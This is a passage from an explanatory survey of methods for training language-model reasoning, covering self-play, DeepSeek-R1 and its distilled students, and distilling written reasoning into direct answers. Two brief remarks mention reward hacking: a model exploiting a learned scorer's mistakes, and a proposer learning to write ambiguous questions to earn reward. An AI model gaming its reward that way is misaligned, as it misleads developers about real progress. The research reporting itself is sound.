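| After two rounds of expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| After further training on preferred steps | 37.75% | 55.25% |

The first round produced the largest gain, and each later round added less than the one before. Li and colleagues think the first round mainly improved performance on easy and moderately hard problems, leaving those that needed longer proofs. Some of the early gain probably came from learning the terms and methods of a new field, which a model only has to do once.

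When Li and colleagues trained the starting model directly on proofs from two textbooks, which a language model had translated into Lean, it proved fewer problems than it had before. The model had learned to imitate the textbooks' style and write valid steps, but those steps often did not help its search. As in ReST-EM, the model's own successful output made better training data.

The last row of the table shows that failed searches are also useful for training. Suppose the model has to prove that the sum of u log(u/v) − u + v over several pairs of positive numbers is at least zero. It can move the v terms into a separate sum, but the remaining part may then be negative. If u and v are both 1, for example, the whole expression is 0 but the part without the v term is −1. Lean accepts the step, and the search then wastes effort on a dead end. Training the model to prefer steps that led to a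 proof over steps like this one raised its single-attempt score by another 9 points.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a model to repair its failed proofs. As the model gets better at repairs, it makes new kinds of errors that the earlier training examples do not cover, so the method uses repeated rounds of expert iteration to keep the examples up to date.

### Absolute Zero: problems without a human source

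*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used no human-written problems in the training that followed pre-training. The model had learned from human text and code, but it now wrote its own problems, and the answers came from running Python code.

As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. A separate program runs the code and rejects it if it causes an error. Otherwise, the program, input and output form a set of three. For example, the program might double each number in a list and add the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. As solver, the model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 12, or work out the program from examples.

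Both roles learn through reinforcement learning. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, and there are penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, s, over several attempts:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1;
- 1 − s otherwise.

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problem that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderately difficult problems. An alternative is the variance of the results, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, use variance to choose which of its earlier attempts a model should try to improve. The table compares the two measures for eight attempts, each either right or wrong.

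| Correct attempts out of eight | Absolute Zero's reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The model may learn more from problems at the edge of its ability, but these yield few correct attempts to learn from. A single success may also be luck, so Absolute Zero's reward can be too high for a problem that the model is unlikely to solve again.

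Zhao and colleagues trained coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. On average, their approach scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models that used reinforcement learning on human-chosen problems. Two 7-billion-parameter models that practised only on code also improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics. These figures cover whole training runs, so they do not show whether the gains were growing or shrinking by the end.

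New problems can help even when they do not closely resemble the target. Jiang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model could not learn one machine-learning task when they trained it on that task alone, but learned it when they trained it on two other tasks at the same time.

Several projects extend the approach beyond code. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one copy of a model, the proposer, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers them using a search tool. As the solver improves, the proposer earns less reward for simple questions, which encourages it to write questions that require several searches. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the roles of challenger and solver.

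Rewarding a proposer for questions the solver struggles with is riskier when no program can check the answers. The solver may give different answers to the same question because it is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or has no correct answer. The proposer could therefore learn to write bad questions instead of difficult ones.

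## DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models trained on reasoning traces from the same project. Like the models in the earlier self-training experiments, DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from problems whose answers a program can check, but on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports tests of all seven models, so readers can compare what a model gains by copying a stronger one with what it gains by training on its own attempts.

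### R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. From it, DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. The team suspected that human solutions would limit the model because they often leave out the checking and reconsidering that lead to an answer.

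DeepSeek used simple rules to set the reward. A response earned an accuracy reward if its final answer matched the answer key or its program passed the tests, and a format reward if it put the reasoning and the answer in the required places. DeepSeek did not use a trained scoring model for reasoning problems, because the model being trained tends to exploit the scorer's mistakes during long training runs.

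The training algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of 16 responses. The algorithm then compares each response's reward r with the rest of the group by computing its advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 also earn the same format reward, the advantages stay the same.

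| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A question the model solves once in 16 attempts therefore has as much influence on training as one it solves 15 times. Rejection sampling would take one training example from the hard question and up to 15 from the easy one. Under either method, the model learns nothing from a question it never solves.

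GRPO also limits how far the model can move. For each response, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD.

Here ρ is the response's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Once a correct response has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising its probability further brings no gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for this drift. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

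Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several responses raised it to 86.7%. Some accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0%, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9%.

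R1-Zero's traces grew longer throughout training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, and both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. R1-Zero thus became more accurate partly by using more inference compute, which also made it slower.

### How much R1-Zero started with

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in the pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

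To test whether reinforcement learning needs such a head start, the team applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning traces common. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce better reasoning in a model that has probably never seen such traces, although 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score.

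Model size also mattered. In early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their longer responses became repetitive. The success of Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that specialised mathematical training can partly make up for small size.

DeepSeek also tried the tree search that had worked for AlphaGo Zero. To keep the search manageable, the team limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, which sometimes left it stuck on poor solutions. The team also could not train a model to judge unfinished reasoning well enough for repeated rounds of search to help. rStar-Math improved over four rounds of search, but it used a much smaller model and checked each step by running code.

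### The distillation inside R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, in four stages:

1. R1-Zero writes several traces for each of a few thousand problems. The team keeps readable ones with correct answers, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. Fine-tuning V3-Base on these "cold-start" traces produces a checkpoint called Dev1.
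2. Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language, turns Dev1 into Dev2.
3. Dev2 writes several solutions to each problem in a much larger set, and the team keeps about 600,000 correct ones. They add about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tune V3-Base on everything. This produces Dev3.
4. A second period of reinforcement learning, which also rewards helpful and harmless replies, turns Dev3 into R1.

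The cold start distils R1-Zero into V3-Base, and the later fine-tuning distils Dev2 into V3-Base. DeepSeek restarted from the base model both times, as STaR and ReST-EM do with their original models. The student has as many parameters as its teacher and still writes long traces, so the purpose is to make the model better and its output more readable, not to make it cheaper to run.

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems. The table compares scores on its hard problems with scores on AIME and on CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school competition.

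| Model | Hard LiveCodeBench problems | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 17.1% | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| Dev1 | 23.2% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Dev2 | 30.4% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Dev3 | 33.2% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| R1 | 34.4% | 79.8% | 78.8% |

Performance on hard programming problems doubled, with gains at every stage. In mathematics, however, training on the small cold-start set lowered the AIME score by 18.9 points, and the remaining stages only just recovered the loss. On CNMO, R1 still scored below R1-Zero. Much of the pipeline therefore recovered performance lost in making the traces readable, and the programming scores alone would overstate how much R1 gained over R1-Zero.

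The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is the best test of distillation. The base model, fine-tuned on selected solutions from Dev2, scored a few points higher than Dev2 on these three tests. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, remained far weaker on its own than with search. One reason is that Dev3 can write traces as long as Dev2's, while the Go network had to play without search. Dev3's training data also included new questions and more software engineering examples, so selection alone may not explain the gain.

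Distillation took much less compute than reinforcement learning. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, while training R1-Zero took 101,000. But DeepSeek went through the sequence only once, so R1 provides little evidence about how many further rounds would have helped.

### The smaller students

DeepSeek used the same data to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, without reinforcement learning. The set contains 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. About 395,000 examples are mathematics and 211,000 are code.

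The table shows both R1 and Dev2 because DeepSeek describes R1 as the smaller models' teacher, but the reasoning traces used to train them came from Dev2. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and MATH-500 is a sample of problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
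| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student came within 1.4 points of Dev2. It trailed by 8.6 points on GPQA, probably because science questions depend more on knowledge, and a smaller model has less room to store it. All the students scored below Dev2 on all four tests.

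How much computation a student saves over R1 depends on its size. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student saves little computation per token, although it needs far less memory. The 70-billion-parameter student uses almost twice as much computation per token as R1. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth as much computation per answer as R1, if its traces are equally long.

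Amplification also worked well on the students. A majority vote over 64 samples raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's AIME score from 55.5% to 83.3%, but raised the score of GPT-4o, which does not write long traces, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A developer could therefore start another round with much better answers than the student gives in a single attempt.

These scores are now old. In May 2025, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* described a model that had 35% as many parameters as R1 and beat it on 17 of 23 tests. The comparisons between training methods are still useful, because they hold the starting model constant.

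### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without training on a larger model's traces. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, about as long as R1-Zero, and compared it with the student trained on Dev2's traces.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
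|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one sample | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test, and on AIME it scored higher with one sample than the other model did with a vote over 64 samples. In Go, the network that learned from its own games overtook the one that imitated people. Here, imitation produced the better model because the student copied a much stronger reasoner.

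The comparison leaves out the training needed to create that reasoner. Without a large model that had already learned by trial and error, the student would have had nothing to copy. The 47.0% also comes from a single training run done when these methods were new, so it doesn't establish an upper limit for models of this size.

DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The results support the first claim well. The second is a reasonable expectation, since none of the distilled models outperformed R1, but the experiment did not test it.

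### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning would improve its students considerably and left this for others to try. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open datasets for training reasoning models, later tested two models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

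| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student | 51.3% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| The two models with added reinforcement learning | 71.0%, 68.3% | 50.7%, 47.3% | 52.9%, 51.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, distillation only | 69.0% | 53.3% | 55.3% |

Reinforcement learning after distillation added 17 to 20 points on AIME 2024, so distilled models can improve beyond what they learn by imitation.

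But OpenThinker3-7B, in the last row, had the highest average of the four without any reinforcement learning. Guha and colleagues trained this model themselves, on 1.2 million examples they had chosen through more than 1,000 experiments. Better data improved imitation by as much as reinforcement learning had improved the older student, so a model that beats one imitator may not have passed what imitation can achieve.

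### What a thousand examples can do

Researchers were training models on other models' reasoning traces before R1 appeared. In November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues reported in *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2* that a model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of traces distilled from OpenAI's o1 could beat o1-preview on AIME. They also warned researchers against relying on this shortcut.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 training examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the final 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

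| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With forced extra reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The last row comes from a method called budget forcing. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces it with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after the added "Wait" and finds three. The benefit levels off after about six repetitions, and forcing the model to continue too often can send it into loops.

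The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 chosen at random, or only by length or variety, gave much lower accuracy on AIME, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Guha and colleagues describe this dataset and *LIMO* (2025) as hand-curated collections of around 1,000 difficult, high-quality problems.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the *s1* result that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained model. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so they more likely teach the model to keep working on a problem and to check what it has written.

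More data can still help. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned from about 800 times as many examples as *s1* and scored 72.6% on AIME, though part of its lead may come from a better teacher, since *s1*'s teacher, Gemini, scored only 60.0%. Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.3% on AIME 2024 after training on 114,000 examples, and a later version trained on 1.2 million scored 69.0%. They also improved the questions and changed the teacher between versions, so the additional data doesn't explain the whole rise.

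### Why wrong traces can still teach

The model that graded the *s1* solutions marked only 53.6% of them correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, but none gave a significant improvement.

The self-training results depended on the filter because training a model on unfiltered samples of its own output mostly reinforces what it already does, so the improvement has to come from selection. A stronger teacher's traces, however, contain useful methods even when the answer is wrong. The verifier therefore matters less for the first distillation from a strong model than for later rounds, in which a model learns from itself.

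### Whether students copy only style

An older result suggests imitation is less useful than these scores imply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's replies. These models copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but they barely closed the accuracy gap with ChatGPT on tasks those replies did not cover.

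Style alone cannot explain the newer students' results, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a confident tone doesn't make it correct. Unlike the older training data, the newer data also includes the steps that led to the answer, not only a polished reply.

Yet the change in the student looks partly stylistic. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured which words became more likely after training on long traces, and found the largest shifts in expressions such as "wait", "But" and "Let". These words can affect the result of the reasoning. A model that writes "wait" is likely to recheck its last step, and budget forcing gained 6.7 points on AIME using that word alone.

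The older warning still holds for knowledge and for unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek's students lagged further behind on science questions than on mathematics. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared models on multi-step tasks that require tools, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored close to zero. That student was trained mostly on single questions and answers, so it had little chance to learn such tasks.

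### Small students and long traces

Reasoning traces that work well for training a large student model can work poorly for a small one. Li and colleagues trained ten student models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One version of each student learned from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and another from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

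| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long traces helped the students with at least 7 billion parameters and hurt the smaller ones. Llama models showed the same pattern. Mixing one long trace with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

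The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Li and colleagues also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest students did better with the small teacher, but both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large one.

DeepSeek's results show that small models can learn from long traces under other conditions. Its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on MATH-500, while Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student scored 56.2% on MATH after training on long traces. DeepSeek used about 100 times as many examples and a base model specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues also found that long traces carried a smaller penalty for such models.

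Their testing method may also have put long traces at a disadvantage, because the models always chose the most probable next token. DeepSeek found that this makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more. The safest conclusion is that a small general model learns poorly from a few thousand long traces.

### Choosing a teacher

A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues found that students learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the target tests. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of teachers and students and also found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did. Very strong teachers often failed with very small students, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student.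 No simple rule based on size or model family predicted the best pair.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the mismatch between large teachers and small students does not always matter in practice. A stronger teacher solves more problems and supplies more training data, which can outweigh the mismatch. The paper advises developers to first check that distillation improves the student at all, and then choose the better-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially.

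The two findings are consistent if both the number of good traces and how well they suit the student matter. When both teachers can solve most of the questions, the stronger one provides few extra traces, so the better teacher is the one whose traces suit the student more. The stronger teacher has a clear advantage when the other fails on most of the questions.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers can also improve stronger students in pre-training, where the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on ordinary text. It also found that making a teacher stronger sometimes makes the student worse. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral's Small 3.1 model was a better pre-training teacher than the larger and more capable Medium 3. Pre-training distillation differs from training on reasoning traces, so these results may not carry over.

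*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether a trace suits a student. The student receives the first part of a correct trace and generates several continuations. If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, for example, the recovery rate from that point is 75%. A low rate means that the student cannot use the teacher's intermediate steps, even though they lead to the right answer.

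This matters for whether the cycle can continue. A model should learn more easily from its own amplified output than from an unrelated model's traces, because that output is closer to what it already produces. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* supports this expectation, finding that teachers from distant model families often gave worse results.

Making the teacher faster can make it less useful, however. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other also trained to write shorter traces. Their average accuracy was almost the same, at 58.98% and 58.92%. The student guided by the first teacher reached 58.96%, but the student guided by the concise one reached only 56.88%, probably because the concise teacher favoured skipping steps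 that the smaller student still needed.

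## Training models to answer with less written reasoning

DeepSeek's students have fewer parameters than R1, but they still write thousands of tokens per question. Ord's cycle needs a student that writes little or no reasoning yet performs as well as a model that reasons at length. AlphaGo Zero's network without search only partly matched its strength with search. Language models can drop their written steps completely on some narrow tasks, but researchers have so far only shortened those steps on harder mathematics.

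### Learning the answer alone

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained Llama-2-70B-chat to answer without writing out its reasoning. In psychology, System 1 is quick, intuitive thought and System 2 is slow, deliberate thought. The model first works through each question several times, and the answer is usually chosen by majority vote, so the method needs no answer key. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that answer straight after the question.

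One task was to join the last letters of given words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rewrote the question in its own words. After training on 200 such questions, it got 98.0% right without rewriting anything. But training on the model's own direct answers, chosen by the same kind of vote, gave 69.5%, so more than half of the 68-point gain came from practising the task and required no slow reasoning.

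In a second task, the model had to say which way up a coin was after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. Training raised direct accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, close to the slow procedure's 77.2%. Here too, part of the difficulty was understanding the question, since adding hints such as "Flip means reverse" to the prompt raised direct accuracy to 66.8% without any training.

The largest saving came from teaching the model to judge which of two replies was better. The slow procedure lists criteria, scores the replies on each, and combines the scores, which takes five to six times as much compute as an ordinary judgement. The distilled model wrote four tokens and agreed with human raters more often than the slow procedure did.

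The method failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Yu and colleagues had the model reason step by step ten times about each question and trained it on 7,461 majority answers. About 43% of those answers were wrong, which probably contributed to the failure. They also point out that mathematics requires a different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. Rewriting a question mainly clarifies it, whereas the steps of a word problem carry out the calculation, and the final number contains little information about how to do it.

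### Removing the steps a few at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) gradually removes the reasoning steps from the training data. For example, the model calculates 12 × 34 as 48 + 360 = 408. It writes each number with its last digit first, so the trace is "84 + 063" and the answer is "804". After the model learns to write the whole trace and the answer, the researchers delete the "8" at the start of the trace and continue training, then delete the "4", and so on until only the question and the answer remain.

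If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the trace, the loss after removing s tokens is

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x).

At each stage the model has to make up for only a few missing tokens. EvoCoT also removes steps one by one, but from the prompt, and its model still writes out its reasoning.

The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million parameters and 12 layers.

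| Multiplication | Trained with full trace | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 digits | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 by 5 digits | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 by 7 digits | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 by 9 digits | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The full trace for multiplying two 9-digit numbers is 246 tokens long, and the model that omits it answers 11 times faster. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of 9-digit numbers and the training set contained only 808,000 examples, so the model must have learned a way to multiply rather than memorised the answers.

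The training is fragile. In tests with 7-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 made it fail, and removing tokens from the end of the trace worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Of two runs with 9-digit numbers that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. Training time also grows with trace length. At 8 tokens per pass, a 246-token trace takes about 31 passes, while a 10,000-token trace from a modern reasoning model would take 1,250.

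On GSM8K, gradual removal recovered only part of what the models lost by not writing their steps.

| Model | Trained with full trace | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Mistral recovered 13 of the 30 points and Phi-3 only 3 of 46, although these traces were typically just 20 or so tokens long.

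GPT-2 Small also failed to absorb the whole trace for 11-digit numbers. With part of the trace left in, it was still more than 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as with the full trace. Deng's earlier paper, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), reported that absorbing more intermediate steps generally takes more layers.

But a lack of layers does not explain every failure. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) trained a two-layer network to multiply 4-digit numbers. The network learned to do this when the written reasoning was gradually removed during training, so two layers were enough. Standard fine-tuning on only questions and answers failed with the same network.

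### How many steps fit into one pass

A transformer processes each token through its layers in a fixed order, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers of sequential work before it produces the next token. Wider layers do more work in parallel but don't raise this limit. A longer question doesn't raise it either, because the model processes all of the question's tokens in parallel.

A model can feed the output of its last layer back to its first layer only by writing a token. A trace of T tokens therefore allows about T times as many sequential steps as a single token. In a 60-layer model, for example, a 1,000-token trace allows up to 60,000 sequential layers before the answer begins, compared with 60 for a one-token answer.

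This is an upper limit, and real traces fall well short of it. Many tokens only complete a phrase. Each token also carries little information from the last layer back to the first, at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens. When processing later tokens, the network can use its internal results from earlier ones, but this does not lengthen the sequence of layers.

A long answer also gives the model extra passes. In the 9-digit multiplication experiment, the answer is 19 tokens long and GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so the model can apply up to 228 layers in sequence by the time it writes the last token. With the trace, the limit would be 3,180.

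A calculation that takes many written steps may need far fewer sequential ones. Multiplying two 9-digit numbers requires 81 single-digit products, which a network can calculate all at once. It can then add the nine rows of the long multiplication in pairs, which takes four rounds of addition instead of eight additions in a row. It could also combine the card shuffles from the earlier example in pairs.

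Other problems appear to have no such shortcut, and computer scientists call them inherently serial. A standard example is computing the output of a logic circuit in which each gate depends on the gates before it. Most computer scientists believe that no parallel method can greatly shorten this work for every circuit, although nobody has proved it. Formal results about transformers rely on assumptions of this kind. If those assumptions hold, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate circuits of every size in one pass, regardless of its training. A model can handle larger circuits by writing down the output of each gate in turn.

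The limit applies to problems that can grow without bound. A sufficiently deep network might still handle every circuit up to a certain size, so the theory does not establish how much of the reasoning on a particular test a given model could learn to do without writing it out.

### Trimming the text

A model that writes a shorter trace has not necessarily learned to do the missing steps internally, because the deleted text may have contributed nothing. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026), a survey of methods in which a model serves as its own teacher, lists reasoning compression separately from methods that build new capabilities into the model.

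*CRISP* (2026) describes a way to shorten a model's written reasoning. The teacher is a copy of the model instructed to solve each problem concisely, and the student learns to write the same way without the instruction. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Test | Reduction in trace length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56% | from 93.0% to 96.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 38% | within about one point |
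| AIME 2025 | 32% | a modest drop |

The reduction was largest on the easiest test. The instruction makes the teacher's traces much shorter on easy problems, so the student learns to cut more there. On hard problems, even the concise teacher writes out most of its steps. The rise in accuracy on MATH-500 suggests that some of the deleted text had been harmful, as in the earlier experiments where longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

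*CRISP* also repeats the cycle, replacing the teacher at regular intervals with a copy of the current student. A fixed teacher stops being useful once the student writes as concisely as it does, but the new copy becomes even more concise when instructed to be. These rounds build on one another, but they mainly make the reasoning shorter. They should stop helping once only necessary steps remain. The training uses no answer key, so developers have to test accuracy separately to find out whether it has removed necessary steps.

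*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation while keeping the reasoning steps. The model periodically pauses, writes a summary, and continues with only the question and the summary in view. The summaries preserve intermediate results, so the model can still carry out a long sequence of dependent steps. Each new token takes less computation because the model has less earlier text to consult. On AIME 2025, the method reduced the time per answer by 32.8% compared with ordinary long reasoning.

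### Moving the work into the network

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to do internally the reasoning steps it no longer writes out. A Qwen3 model first writes a full reasoning trace for each training problem, and the researchers keep the problems it solves correctly. The teacher then receives the problem and the first part of the trace. The student receives only the problem, but learns to write what the teacher would write next. If the teacher receives the whole trace, the student learns to write the solution immediately.

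The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy and average response length on GSM8K and graph colouring. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.

| Model | GSM8K | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, thinking turned off | 86%, 260 tokens | 29%, 1,500 tokens |
| Before training, thinking turned on | 94%, 2,300 tokens | 92%, 6,000 tokens |
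| Trained with the whole trace hidden | 92%, about 290 tokens | 12%, 70 tokens |

On GSM8K, the student scored within two points of the teacher while writing about an eighth as much text. Its responses still contained a few hundred tokens, enough to write out a solution to a grade-school problem. The fairest comparison is with the same model before training, with thinking turned off, which wrote almost as little and scored 86%. Training added about six points at that length, which is a real improvement, but the model is still far from doing all its reasoning internally.

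Graph colouring is harder to do without written steps, because each choice restricts later ones and a mistake may only show up many points later. Hiding the whole trace left the student worse than the untrained model. Hiding 30% to 70% of it gave accuracies of 95.8% to 97.5% with between half and two-thirds of the teacher's tokens. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the student needs some written steps for this task.

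One of the paper's comparisons weakens this conclusion. A student trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions alone scored 88.7% on graph colouring with 68 tokens per response, so a network of this size can colour familiar kinds of graph directly. The skill did not carry over to harder, unfamiliar graphs that required six colours, on which the student scored only 11.4%. The student also could no longer solve any GSM8K problems. The 12% result therefore shows that one training method failed, but it does not show that written steps are essential.

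It is also unclear how much of the shortening came from hiding the trace. A GSM8K student trained with nothing hidden wrote about as little as one trained with 70% hidden, possibly because every student started in non-thinking mode. Kalwar and colleagues report that the partly masked students' traces read as if they began in the middle of an argument, which fits their explanation. The multiplication results are stronger evidence of internal work, because it is almost impossible to get an 18-digit product right without calculating it.

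### What frontier models do without a trace

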